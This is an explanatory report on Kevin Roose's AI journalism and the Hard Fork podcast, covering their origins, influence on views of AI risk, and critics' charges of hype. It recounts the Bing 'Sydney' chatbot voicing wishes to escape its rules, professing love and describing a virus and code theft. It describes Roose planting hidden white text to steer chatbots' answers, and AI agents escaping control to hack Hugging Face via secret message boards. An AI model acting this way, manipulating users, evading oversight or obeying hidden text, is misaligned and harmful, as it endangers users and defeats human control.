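# Kevin Roose's AI coverage: its reception, its influence and its link to the Hard Fork podcast

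## What were The Shift and Hard Fork, and how were they connected?

Kevin Roose is an American journalist who wrote The Shift, a technology column in The New York Times, from 2017 to 2026. From October 2022 to September 2026 he also hosted Hard Fork, a weekly Times podcast, with Casey Newton, who runs the technology newsletter Platformer. The column and the podcast both started out covering the technology business at large and came to deal mostly with artificial intelligence. They returned repeatedly to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at any cognitive task, and to AI risk, the danger that advanced AI causes catastrophic harm or escapes human control. Roose and Newton took both ideas seriously earlier than most of the mainstream press, which brought them a following and lasting critics.

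Roose covered Wall Street before he covered technology. In *Leaving The Times*, his farewell post of June 2026, he says that the Times financial columnist Floyd Norris liked his first book, a memoir of a semester undercover at an evangelical college, and told him over lunch in 2010 that business reporting was underrated. The paper hired him the next year to cover investment banks for DealBook, its financial news service. Chris Roush, who tracks journalists' jobs at the trade site Talking Biz News, reported in *New York magazine hires NYT biz reporter* (Roush, 2012) that Roose was moving to the magazine's website as lead business writer. In *Roose joining New York Times as biz columnist* (Roush, 2017), he printed the memo in which the Times business editor, Ellen Pollock, welcomed Roose back after a spell as an executive at the media company Fusion.

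Pollock's memo described The Shift as a "reported column" on "the intersection of business, tech and power". In a reported column, the writer gathers facts as a news reporter does, then argues a view of them under a personal byline. The Shift belonged to the business desk, so readers found Roose's judgments about technology among the news rather than on the opinion pages.

Roose was already covering AI before the chatbots arrived, but it was one of many subjects. The New York Times' *Kevin Roose*, a speaker's biography on a Times event page, describes his column, The Shift, as examining "the intersection of technology, business and culture". IAPP's *Kevin Roose*, a similar profile from an association of privacy professionals, lists automation, social media, disinformation and digital wellness among his topics. He investigated deepfakes early and wrote about breaking his own phone habit. In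 March 2021 he auctioned a column as a non-fungible token, a certificate of ownership recorded on a blockchain, and the buyer's $560,000 went to charity. Also in 2021, he published *Futureproof*, a book of advice for people facing automation.

### A crypto show that became an AI show

Roose became keen on podcasting around 2018, when he guest-hosted an episode of The Daily, the Times's news podcast, and got a warmer response than any of his print stories had. In 2020 he hosted Rabbit Hole, an eight-part series on internet radicalization. Afterwards he listened to every show in the iTunes top 100 to learn why they succeeded, and decided he mostly liked loose conversations between hosts who got on. He proposed such a show to the Times with Newton, a friend who had been a star reporter at The Verge and had a background in improv comedy.

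Newton (2026) writes in *What was Hard Fork?* that he and Roose first pitched the show in 2021, when Silicon Valley was "in the throes of crypto mania" and they assumed they would cover the effort to rebuild the internet on the blockchain. They planned a three-host roundtable called "Not Gonna Make It", after a taunt that crypto investors aimed at people who stayed out. The Times turned down the pitch.

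Then Kara Swisher, a veteran technology journalist, left her Times podcast, Sway, and the paper gave Roose and Newton its feed, the channel that delivers new episodes to subscribers. Their second-choice name, Hard Fork, also came from crypto, where it means a change to a blockchain's rules that splits the chain in two. The feed's archive still includes Swisher-era episodes from mid-2022, such as an interview with the producer David Ellison about *Top Gun: Maverick*. Taking over the feed gave Hard Fork an audience from its first day, but Roose paraphrases the early reviews as "who put these idiots in my Kara Swisher feed".

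The launch announcement, which the trade magazine Editor & Publisher carried as *Introducing 'Hard Fork,' a new podcast from The New York Times*, gave a premiere date of October 7, 2022, with new episodes on Fridays. It listed the metaverse, the future of social media and AI-generated art as topics. The New York Times titled the October 21 episode "Generative AI is Here. Who Should Control It?", more than a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The hosts had therefore noticed generative AI before the public did, but it was one of several topics, and they covered Elon Musk at least as much in the first episodes.

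The show was lucky in its timing. Musk bought Twitter within weeks of the premiere, while Newton was breaking story after story about the company. ChatGPT came out a few weeks later, and Roose had the book and the industry sources to make use of it. The hosts describe the resulting turn to AI a little differently. Roose says they "decided to focus pretty much exclusively on AI", while Newton says AI became the show's "organizing principle" and they made room for other stories. The 2026 episodes listed on the *Hard Fork* page of StationLM, a podcast directory, fit Newton's account better, since they also cover prediction markets, Tim Cook's legacy at Apple and bans on social media for teenagers, though most weeks have AI in the title. Newton also gives audience growth as a reason for the change: "The more we talked about AI, the more people listened."

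A typical episode of The New York Times' *Hard Fork* had three parts. In late August 2026, the hosts opened with a big story, such as Meta's settlement over social media addiction or OpenAI's pause in training new models, then interviewed a guest and closed with a game or a comic run through the headlines, according to the episode notes on Apple Podcasts. Guests that month included people from outside the industry, such as the historian Jill Lepore; the president of METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models; and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a returning guest who argues that AI is a "normal technology."

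### How the column and the podcast fed each other

On Fridays, Roose discussed his week's reporting for the paper on Hard Fork. After he returned from the AI Action Summit in Paris, an international meeting of governments and companies, in February 2025, The New York Times billed the next episode as his report on a rush toward AGI with "a conspicuous lack of action on the safety front". A few months later he attended the unveiling of an eye-scanning orb, which also became a segment. The clearest case of overlap is his February 2023 conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney. It ran as a newspaper article, but Newton counts it among the show's milestones in his history of the podcast.

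Hard Fork also directed listeners to Times articles, which its episode notes listed under "Additional Reading". At least once, the paper printed a conversation between the hosts, under the title "Everyone Is Using A.I. for Everything". Peter Greene, a longtime high school English teacher who blogs as Curmudgucation, hated it and quotes it at length in his post *AI, Facing the Dark, and Human Sparknotes*. In one passage, Roose likens a chatbot to an assistant with a dozen doctorates who is on ketamine about 30 percent of the time. The comparison is quick and half joking, in the style of a podcast, but printing it in the newspaper presented it as a considered position.

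In 2023, when he and Newton were guests on Longform, a podcast of interviews with nonfiction writers, Roose remarked that print pieces "feel so permanent, they feel so definitive". He said that on a podcast the two of them could return to a subject, change their minds, or say "ask me again in a month". Newton added that listeners enjoy being slightly confused, an idea he thought many editors would scoff at. This account is the hosts' own and flatters them, but it does explain a real difference in how Roose used the two formats. He had to commit to a claim in his column, but on the podcast he could think aloud each week about claims he had not settled.

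The two outlets also drew on the same people. Newton writes that executives from OpenAI, its rival Anthropic and Google became regular guests soon after ChatGPT appeared, and that the hosts asked them from the beginning how they planned to build their systems safely. Roose was therefore hosting executives for friendly conversations while reporting on their companies for the paper. He later interviewed insiders at all three companies for a book, *The AGI Chronicles*. Reporters on any beat face a similar tension, but an unusual amount of this relationship took place in public, where listeners could judge the questions for themselves.

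Roose was a Times employee, and both his column and Hard Fork were part of his job. His co-host, Newton, was an outside partner who had never worked at the paper. The Times called him an independent journalist in its launch announcement, and he speaks "as somebody who does not work at the New York Times" in an episode about the show's music (Swell AI, *Transcript for The Music Episode*). His main business was Platformer, which he founded in 2020 and which has more than 200,000 weekly readers, according to his biography page, *Casey Newton*. The Times therefore controlled only one of the two publications the Hard Fork hosts wrote for.

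### How large the podcast was

Roose counted 200 episodes of Hard Fork in nearly four years. The directory Play Podcasts lists the same number, with a median length of an hour and seven minutes, which suggests a total of roughly 220 hours. By Roose's count, the hosts interviewed Sam Altman of OpenAI twice, Dario Amodei of Anthropic twice and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind three times. They also sold out two live shows in San Francisco, the first in June 2025. The second, whose guests included Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, appeared in the podcast's feed in June 2026.

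Audience size is another matter. Neither the Times nor the hosts appear to have published a figure for listeners or downloads. Roose says only that the show was soon "doing respectable numbers", and Rephonic, a company that estimates podcast audiences, shows its estimate to paying customers. The public substitutes are rough:

| Measure | Result | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's US technology chart, July 27, 2025 | 3rd | My Podcast Data |
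| Spotify's US technology chart, same day | 8th | My Podcast Data |
| Listener ratings across four podcast apps | 9,889, averaging 4.5 | Podnews |

Chart positions from My Podcast Data put *Hard Fork* near the top of its category, including fourth on Apple's technology charts in Britain and Canada. Charts only rank shows against one another, however, and technology is a smaller field than news or comedy. The ratings total displayed by the trade newsletter Podnews counts only people who rated the show, an unknown fraction of its listeners. *Time* magazine put *Hard Fork* on its list of the 100 best podcasts ever, which shows esteem but doesn't measure its audience. The Times limited the reach of older episodes by reserving them for subscribers. *Hard Fork* can fairly be called one of the leading technology podcasts in the English-speaking world, but outsiders cannot tell how large its audience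 is.

### The break with the Times

On June 18, 2026, Roose announced that he was leaving *The New York Times*. Roush (2026), in *Tech columnist Roose departing NY Times*, reported the same day that he would leave in August and start a media venture about AI with Newton. Roose explained in his post that they wanted to "build something we would own". He did not complain about the paper, which he called "the best news organization in America". Newton, writing in September, jokingly blamed founder culture, saying that anyone who spends enough time in San Francisco will itch to start a company. Roush (2026), in *Roose, Newton sign with talent agency*, reported that they had signed with the talent agency UTA within a week of the announcement.

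The hosts first planned to finish in August and retired their recurring segments one by one that month, but the final episode came out on September 18. It included a long round of listeners' questions and a discussion of why AI safety had suddenly become a mainstream topic. Newton had published his farewell the day before.

It was their final episode, but the Times kept the name and the feed, which Roose and Newton had taken over from Swisher four years earlier. The listings for *Hard Fork* show that an episode of another Times podcast, *The Ezra Klein Show*, ran in its slot on September 25. On October 1 a two-minute announcement introduced the writer Max Read as guest host "for the next few months", with a changing panel of Times reporters. AI was still the main subject, and Read's second full episode covered Anthropic's attempts to give its chatbot, Claude, a moral character. The Times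 does not appear to have named a successor for The Shift.

Their new show is Machine Gods, which their own company makes in partnership with the public broadcaster NPR. NPR (2026) announced it on September 16 as a "video-first" program that would run twice a week from October and air on member radio stations in early 2027. Podnews' *A new home for Kevin Roose and Casey Newton* (2026) described the partnership as the first deal under NPR's new chief content officer. The show had begun by October 22. *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026) reported that the first episode covered misbehaving AI agents and the government's response to them, and that the hosts invited two safety researchers OpenAI had just fired to join the second.

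Roush (2026) reported in *Tech columnist Roose joining The Atlantic* on September 29 that The Atlantic had taken Roose on as a contributing writer. His column and podcast, which had been under one employer for four years, are now under separate ones.

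## What effect did the coverage have on how people see AI risk?

Microsoft changed a product within days of one of Roose's columns, but it is much harder to establish whether his coverage changed what the public believes about AI risk. Roose, Newton and the book trade have all described his influence as large, but they benefit from saying so. Most of the claims about his influence go back to a single evening in February 2023. Pollsters don't have the same interest in the answer, but their polls measure people's opinions without identifying what caused them.

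### The conversation with Sydney

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft gave a limited group of testers a new version of its Bing search engine, with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Roose liked it at first and wrote that it had replaced Google as his favorite search engine. On the evening of February 14, he talked with the chatbot for more than two hours.

Roose described the session in his February 16 column, *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023). The Times also published the transcript, so readers can see how he steered the conversation. He began by asking about the chatbot's name, code name and rules, and got cheerful, evasive replies. When he asked whether it wished it could change any of its rules, it said no. He then brought up the "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of their personality that people hide and repress. The chatbot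 said it didn't know whether it had one. Roose suggested that such a self might wish to see images or change its rules, and asked for an answer "as unfiltered as possible".

The chatbot's reply, which made the column famous, began with a disclaimer: "this is not the real me. This is just an experiment." The chatbot then wrote that it was tired of being controlled by the Bing team and wanted to be free, powerful and alive. It also wrote that it wanted to change its rules, which it had denied a few minutes earlier and which Roose had just suggested. In the column, Roose says that the answer was hypothetical and that he had prodded for it, but he leaves out the disclaimer and his suggestion, which appear only in the transcript. When he probed again later, the chatbot wrote about engineering a deadly virus and stealing nuclear access codes, and a safety filter erased the message.

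Roose's steering explains less of the second hour of the conversation. The chatbot told him that its name was Sydney, Microsoft's code name for it during development, and that it was in love with him. It also said that he didn't love his wife and that their Valentine's Day dinner had been boring. When he tried to change the subject by asking for help buying a rake, it gave him advice, then went back to declaring its love. Roose hadn't asked for any of this. But he had earlier told the chatbot that he liked its being "honest and vulnerable", and language models tend to continue in the tone of the conversation so far.

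Roose wrote that Sydney was not sentient, that it could not do any of the destructive things it described, and that most people would never use Bing this way. But he no longer thought factual errors were the biggest problem with chatbots. He now worried that they would learn to influence people, "sometimes persuading them to act in destructive and harmful ways", and might eventually become able to carry out dangerous acts themselves. AI safety researchers had discussed both possibilities for years, but few readers of a general newspaper had seen them connected to a product they could soon use.

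### What Microsoft changed

On February 15, before the column came out, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that the company might experiment with limiting the length of conversations. Scott said he didn't know why the chatbot had told Roose it loved him, and called the exchange "part of the learning process".

Microsoft published a post subtitled "Learning from our first week" in its *The new Bing & Edge* series on Wednesday night, and Roose's column appeared the next morning, according to the technology news site GeekWire. Microsoft acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or drift from "our designed tone". It said this happened because long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes reflected the user's tone. The post mentions "2 hour chat sessions" but doesn't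 name anyone.

The cap followed on February 17, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Why is Microsoft limiting Bing chatbot to only five questions per session?* The notice, also in Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* series, allowed five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and its reply. After the fifth turn the user had to clear the conversation and start a new topic, so Roose could not have had his conversation under these rules. Microsoft repeated that very long sessions confuse the model, and added that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns. About 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages.

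Microsoft soon loosened Bing Chat's turn limits. Digital Trends' *Microsoft is slowly lifting Bing Chat's restrictive turn limits* reports that the daily limit rose from 50 turns to 60, to 100 on February 24, and then to 120, with ten per session. Microsoft also kept expanding the product. On February 22, less than a week after the fixes, it announced that it was bringing the chatbot to phones, according to the Associated Press' *Microsoft is bringing its Bing chatbot to a phone near you* (2023).

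Roose also shares the credit with other testers. WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* describes how Bing compared Matt O'Brien, an Associated Press reporter, to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. Simon Willison, a software developer, says in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing* (2023) that the collection of strange Bing replies on his blog drew more than a million visitors, so the story reached many people without the Times. Even so, Mollman (2023), writing in Fortune as Microsoft and OpenAI tried to reassure the public, called Roose's case perhaps the most prominent. The column probably hastened a limit that Microsoft was already considering, though the company credited users' feedback in general in its notices.

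### Claims of a wider effect

Newton goes much further, writing in his farewell to Hard Fork that the conversation "captivated the world and brought AI safety discussions into the mainstream". Newton is Roose's business partner, and he made the claim in a post promoting their new podcast. Roose says on his own website that the conversation "sparked a global debate about AI safety". In its listing for Roose's latest book, *AGI Chronicles*, the bookseller Booktopia says only that his account "became worldwide news".

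The bookseller's version is the easiest to support. News organizations covered the exchange within days, and by February 21 Roose was a guest on a podcast from The Ringer (2023), a sports and culture site. The host introduced him by calling AI one of the most important stories of the decade. This shows that the exchange drew attention from other journalists. Newton's version would also require evidence that people who had ignored AI safety took it up because of Sydney. No official appears to have publicly cited the column as the reason for a law or an inquiry, and Scott's remarks to Roose remain the clearest response from anyone with power over the technology.

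### The rise in public concern

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, has asked Americans since 2021 how they feel about the increased use of AI in daily life. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* gives the whole series:

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned | Under-30s more concerned |
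|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% |

Concern about AI rose 14 points between two Pew Research Center surveys, the first in December 2022 and the second from July 31 to August 6, 2023. Pew published the results of the second survey, of 11,201 adults, in *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*. Alec Tyson of Pew told TechNewsWorld that the rise was "a notable shift in public opinion". Roose's column about Sydney appeared between the two surveys, which could make it look like a cause of the rise.

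Much else happened in AI between Pew's surveys in December 2022 and at the end of July 2023. ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released only on November 30, went from a novelty to a tool that students and office workers used every day. OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, on March 14. A week later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful models, with Elon Musk among the signatories. In May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to speak freely about the dangers. That month Hollywood's writers also went on strike with AI among their grievances, Sam Altman testified before the Senate, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Because Pew ran no survey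 in between, its figures cannot separate the effects of these events.

The United States has roughly 260 million adults, so a 14-point rise in concern represents about 36 million people. The Times had around 9.6 million subscribers at the end of 2022, some of them abroad. If every one of them had read the column and changed their answer because of it, concern would have risen by less than four points. The story also reached many people secondhand, through television, social media and other papers, but those outlets and the other testers' stories would then be partly responsible for any effect. Concern rose by similar amounts in every age group, from 13 points among adults under 30 to 16 among those over 50. Something nearly everyone encountered, such as ChatGPT itself, fits that pattern better than a newspaper column does.

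Pew's question is also a poor measure of how people see AI risk. Someone who fears for a job, dislikes AI-generated pictures or worries about cheating in schools can be "more concerned than excited" without ever thinking about machines escaping human control. In the latest survey, from June 2026, 71 percent of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, up from 64 percent in 2024. The overall share who were more concerned than excited stayed between 50 and 52 percent from 2023 to 2026, the years when Roose and Newton devoted most of their podcast to AI. Concern kept rising only among adults under 30.

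YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI causing human extinction. By September 2026, the figure had risen to 61 percent for liberals but was almost unchanged for conservatives, at 44 percent. Since the Times has a mostly liberal readership, its coverage might have contributed. But liberals had also seen technology executives grow close to the Trump administration, which gave them a separate reason to distrust the industry, and the poll doesn't show how much either factor mattered.

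### How the story reached other chatbots

The Sydney coverage also affected AI systems themselves. Companies train language models on text from the web, which after February 2023 included many articles that mentioned Roose alongside a chatbot's breakdown. Some of Sydney's admirers blamed him for the limits later placed on the chatbot. Models learn which words tend to appear together, so they can pick up these associations and reproduce them when a user asks about him.

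In 2024 readers began sending Roose examples of chatbots that described him with suspicion. The harshest was a long rant from Meta's Llama 3 that ended in a declaration of hatred. That August he wrote a column about trying to change the chatbots' answers. He consulted a company that helps brands improve what chatbots write about them, and researchers who had studied how hidden strings of text can manipulate a model. Then he added flattering statements about himself to his website, hidden from visitors in white text on a white background that software could still read. He included a joke about a Nobel Prize for building orphanages on the moon. Roose writes on the site that it "worked, sort of." Some chatbots began describing him more favorably, and at least one identified the moon story as a joke.

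Editing a web page cannot alter what a model has already learned in training, but many chatbots also search the web while composing an answer, and hidden text can reach them that way within days. The success of Roose's experiment therefore shows that search results can change a chatbot's answers. It doesn't prove that training data caused the original hostile answers about him, which is a plausible inference that outsiders cannot check without access to the data. There is also no evidence that chatbots' answers about Roose changed anyone's opinion of AI risk, though the episode did give Times readers a concrete demonstration that strangers can tamper with the answers they get.

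### Two later stories

On June 4, 2024, Roose reported that a group of current and former OpenAI employees accused the company of recklessly racing toward AGI. The group published an open letter the same day, asking AI companies to stop using confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements to silence people with safety concerns. The employees had organized themselves and written the letter, and Roose contributed interviews with them, above all with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher who had quit after losing confidence in the company. Roose brought the group a much larger audience, but the most concrete reform came before his article. Kelsey Piper of Vox had exposed OpenAI's restrictive exit agreements in May, and OpenAI had already begun releasing former staff from them.

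His column that October was about Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide after months of intense conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. Roose interviewed the boy's mother, Megan Garcia, and described messages in which her son had confided in the chatbot. Character.AI announced new protections for minors that week, but Garcia was also filing a lawsuit against the company, which gave it a reason to act regardless of the column. Her lawsuit later gave courts and legislators a concrete case to consider. The column made the death widely known and drew attention to a harm that had already happened, unlike the future dangers Roose had raised after Sydney.

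### The alarm of 2026 and *The AGI Chronicles*

Public worry about AI escaping control grew sharply in the summer of 2026, mostly because of events at the AI companies themselves. Futrelle (2026) recounts them in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, an essay in the left-wing magazine The Nation. In late July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped its control during a test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta then reported that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. In late August, a 91-page outside investigation found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated the Hugging Face attack through secret message boards they had built. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

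Jacob Coxon then resigned from Anthropic in September, accusing it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Two more researchers, one from Anthropic and one from Google DeepMind, later announced that they were leaving for METR.

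Pollsters soon found widespread alarm. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, although respondents worried even more about people using AI to harm others. A September poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, published on October 8, Bull (2026) put that majority at 64 percent. The pollsters asked different questions, so their results don't form a trend. Pew's latest figures come from June, before the first disclosure.

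*The AGI Chronicles*, Roose's account of the race to build AGI, appeared on October 6 and draws on more than 150 interviews. Its listing on NetGalley, a site that distributes advance copies, calls it an instant New York Times bestseller and quotes the biographer Walter Isaacson, who found it "exciting and brilliantly reported". Roose's website advertises starred reviews from Publishers Weekly and Kirkus, two trade publications that assess books for shops and libraries. The Kirkus review presents the book as a record of the decade in which "computational statistics morphed into AI", for better or worse. No comparably prominent unfavorable review appears to have followed by early December. However, trade reviews and endorsements tend to be favorable, and the critics who had disputed Roose's columns for years don't write them.

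The dates largely show that public concern came before the book. CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI*, which aired on October 1, five days before publication, opened by describing the world as already "awakening" to the threat. Here & Now's *Kevin Roose details the feuds driving the AI race* (2026) used nearly the same image on October 9 and dated the change to "the past month or so". NPR's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026) also put the insiders' warnings first, and credited the book with showing that technology executives had been fighting over the danger for a decade or more. NPR was by then Roose's partner in Machine Gods and had reason to flatter him, yet it did not claim that he had started the alarm. Roose had chosen the subject and gathered his interviews well before most people were worried about it, but OpenAI's agents had already frightened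 the public by the time the book came out.

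## Why do critics call the coverage hype, and are they right?

Critics who call Roose's coverage hype mean that it credits AI with more ability or importance than the evidence supports, but their complaints differ. Some say he overstates what the technology can do. Others object to the words he uses to describe it, to his reliance on people who work at AI companies, or to his interest in future catastrophes while AI is already doing harm. Progress in AI since 2025 is relevant to the first complaint but doesn't settle the others, because a reporter can be right that a product works and still describe it misleadingly or help its maker sell it.

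### What AI can do

In *Not a Coder?* (2025), an Irish Times reprint of his February 27, 2025 New York Times column, Roose described building apps without knowing how to program. He did it by "vibecoding", which means telling an AI model in plain English what a program should do and letting it write the code. His main example was LunchBox Buddy, an app that would look at a photo of his fridge and suggest a school lunch for his son. He asked a tool called Bolt to make it, and about ten minutes later he had an app that suggested a turkey sandwich.

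Roose called the experience "mind-blowing", but he reported failures too. The AI invented customer reviews for a local tire shop and dropped half of a long story he was turning into a website. After weeks of trying, he still had no program that could answer his email. He thought vibecoding was probably best for hobby projects, but said that might soon change.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, published a rebuttal on March 2 titled *Decoding (and debunking) Hard Fork's Kevin Roose*. He objected first that the app was a poor test. Code for turning fridge photos into recipes was already on the web, including a project called Deep-food, and the models had presumably trained on it. Roose therefore couldn't tell whether the AI had solved a new problem or reproduced an old solution, and Marcus thought he was negligent not to ask.

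Marcus cited the 80:20 rule, which holds that engineers often find it easy to get a solution 80 percent right and extremely hard to finish the last 20 percent. Driverless cars had been stuck at that point for decades, and he expected errors in AI-written code to last as long. He also argued that writing code is easier than debugging it or maintaining it years later. If a recipe called for more eggs than the fridge held, a user who couldn't read code couldn't fix the app. That hardly matters for lunch, but it could for a program that sends email. Marcus also couldn't get the column's live demonstration to work on his iPad. He complained that the Times had let Roose publish without running his ideas past experts. He feared that parents would steer children away from learning to code, when in his view big projects would need experienced software architects for at least another decade or two.

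Roose made a much larger claim on March 14, in a Times column titled "Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready." He predicted that one or more companies would claim to have built AGI, "probably in 2026 or 2027" but possibly in 2025, according to the full text in Oman Observer's *AI will soon be smarter than humans*. He expected people to argue about whether it was "real" AGI, but thought these arguments would mostly not matter. He also predicted that powerful AI would generate trillions of dollars over the next decade, and wrote that no government had a realistic plan for it.

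Part of his evidence was that the people building AI were alarmed by it. Demis Hassabis put AGI three to five years away. Dario Amodei told Roose that a very large number of systems "much smarter than humans at almost everything" were a year or two away. Roose granted that executives profit from such talk, so he also cited people outside the companies, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He also pointed to the models' progress. OpenAI's standard model GPT-4o had scored 9 percent on a hard mathematics competition, while o1, released several months later and trained to reason at length, scored 74 percent. Programmers told him that AI now did most of their coding. He acknowledged that his timing could be wrong, but thought people should start preparing even if AGI didn't arrive until 2036.

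By late 2026, Marcus's expectations about programming looked much less accurate than Roose's. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) described how one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude moved about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days. A port of that size can't work unless errors are fixed along the way, and one person could not have fixed them all by hand. Even so, Marcus was right that a large project would still need an expert in charge. A port also starts from a working original, so it tests the ability to design new software less than the ability to sustain a long task.

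Roose's own projects had grown too. In January 2026 he told Hard Fork listeners that he had rebuilt Pocket, a discontinued app for saving articles, in about two hours. According to the Applied AI Observer, his version includes a browser extension and a mobile app, and he got a text-to-speech feature working in five minutes by asking Claude for it. Roose, who couldn't code, was now extending a program he already had, which Marcus had doubted non-coders could do. But Pocket was another existing product, and the only evidence of how well the copy works is Roose's own account.

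The failures that remain are closer to what Marcus meant. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. The models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. These results fall short of AGI and make Amodei's estimate, whose window ends in early 2027, look too early.

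Roose's forecast of when a company will claim AGI is a weak test of his judgment, because a company can make that claim whenever it likes. His underlying view that the models had not reached a plateau and that most people underestimated them was correct, and the skeptics who expected progress to slow were wrong. But Marcus had the stronger argument about evidence, because a lunch app could not show what Roose wanted it to.

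### Words that imply a mind

In May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, which could hold a spoken conversation. Roose found it telling that the company's employees greeted ChatGPT politely and cheered its answers. He wrote that people were getting chatbots with "playful intelligence" and "basic emotional intuition", modeled on the AI companion in the film *Her*.

*If Kevin Roose Was ChatGPT With A Spray-On Beard, Could Anyone Tell?*, an essay on the sports and culture site Defector, is mostly abuse, but it also argues that Roose was too credulous. It says the OpenAI employees who liked the product were paid to promote it, so their affection revealed no more than the enthusiasm of actors in a T-Mobile commercial. It also says Roose let a company that was selling something define "intelligence" and "intuition" for him, based on a sales demonstration.

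Defector's essay is unfair about Roose's caution. It treats a single "if", about the speed of the replies, as the only skepticism in his article, yet it also quotes him saying that the employees knew they weren't talking to a sentient being and that some of their behavior "may be showmanship". Its objection to the phrase "emotional intuition" is stronger. Roose had watched software produce a warm tone of voice on stage, and the phrase implies that the software understands feelings.

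In April 2025, Roose wrote about model welfare, the question of whether AI systems could have interests that deserve moral consideration. He reported that more experts were taking AI consciousness seriously "as A.I. systems grow more intelligent". Defector's *Only Kevin Roose's Editors Despise Him More Than I Do* called the word "intelligent" an editorial failure. The essay makes a better argument about rights. Roose had mentioned that people fall in love with chatbots and that the smartest systems beat humans in some fields, then asked whether an AI might at some point deserve the consideration given to animals. The essay replied that nobody thinks a person should lose rights for being unloved or less clever than others, so being loved or clever can't be what earns them.

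This is a sound reply to part of Roose's question, though researchers who study model welfare care mainly about whether a system can experience anything. Defector's claim that AI systems are not intelligent in any sense that matters is weaker. Many people in the field use "intelligent" to mean skilled at a wide range of tasks, and in that sense the models were plainly becoming more intelligent. Roose's mistake was to use the word alongside "consciousness" without saying which sense he meant.

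Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, are among the AI-ethics writers who focus on present harms, corporate power and misleading language about machines. In *The AI Con*, an episode of their podcast on language, Gillon and Figueroa (2025) asked the two about Roose's model-welfare column. Hanna, who had skimmed it, called him "probably the worst offender" among overly credulous technology journalists. Bender said that in his conversation with Sydney he had entered a long interactive fiction and lost track of the fact that it was fiction.

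Roose hadn't entirely lost track, since he told readers that Sydney was not sentient. But leaving out the chatbot's disclaimer made the fiction harder to see. Bender's broader theory of chatbots explains why this matters: people understand language by reflexively imagining a speaker with intentions. A chatbot's use of "I" can lead them to imagine a speaker where none exists, and a reporter who writes about its intuition or wishes strengthens that impression.

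A better model would not weaken Bender's argument, because more fluent text makes the speaker that readers imagine behind it more convincing. But some events are hard to describe without language that suggests a mind. Reporters had to describe how OpenAI's agents coordinated their attack on Hugging Face, for example, and "coordinated" is hard to improve on because it describes behavior that an investigator can check in the logs. The critics are right about "emotional intuition", since a stage demonstration cannot establish that a model has such an inner ability.

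### Reliance on company insiders

Marcus's essay on LunchBox Buddy also discussed a Hard Fork interview with Amodei from the same week. He wrote that Roose and Newton accepted nearly everything Amodei said, "doing more to channel Amodei than to challenge him", and noted that Newton's boyfriend had recently gone to work for Anthropic. Audrey Watters, a longtime critic of education technology, made a similar complaint in *The Booster Shot* about an interview with a guest from outside the AI companies, MacKenzie Price, whose Alpha Schools advertise two hours of learning a day. After listening to half of the episode, Watters called the hosts arguably two of the industry's biggest boosters.

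Max Read, later Hard Fork's guest host, made the most careful version of this argument. In a *Q&A* with the Columbia Journalism Review (2025), he accepted that people in the industry talk about AGI but said journalists should keep some distance from the industry's vocabulary. The term has no agreed, measurable definition, so readers can't tell what a reporter is predicting. It is also commercially useful, because a company on the verge of AGI can raise money more easily. At the time, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft let OpenAI end the partnership once its board declared that it had achieved AGI. In his newsletter, Read cited a report that the two companies had tied AGI to about $100 billion in profits. A columnist who treated AGI as real and imminent was therefore helping Sam Altman, intentionally or not.

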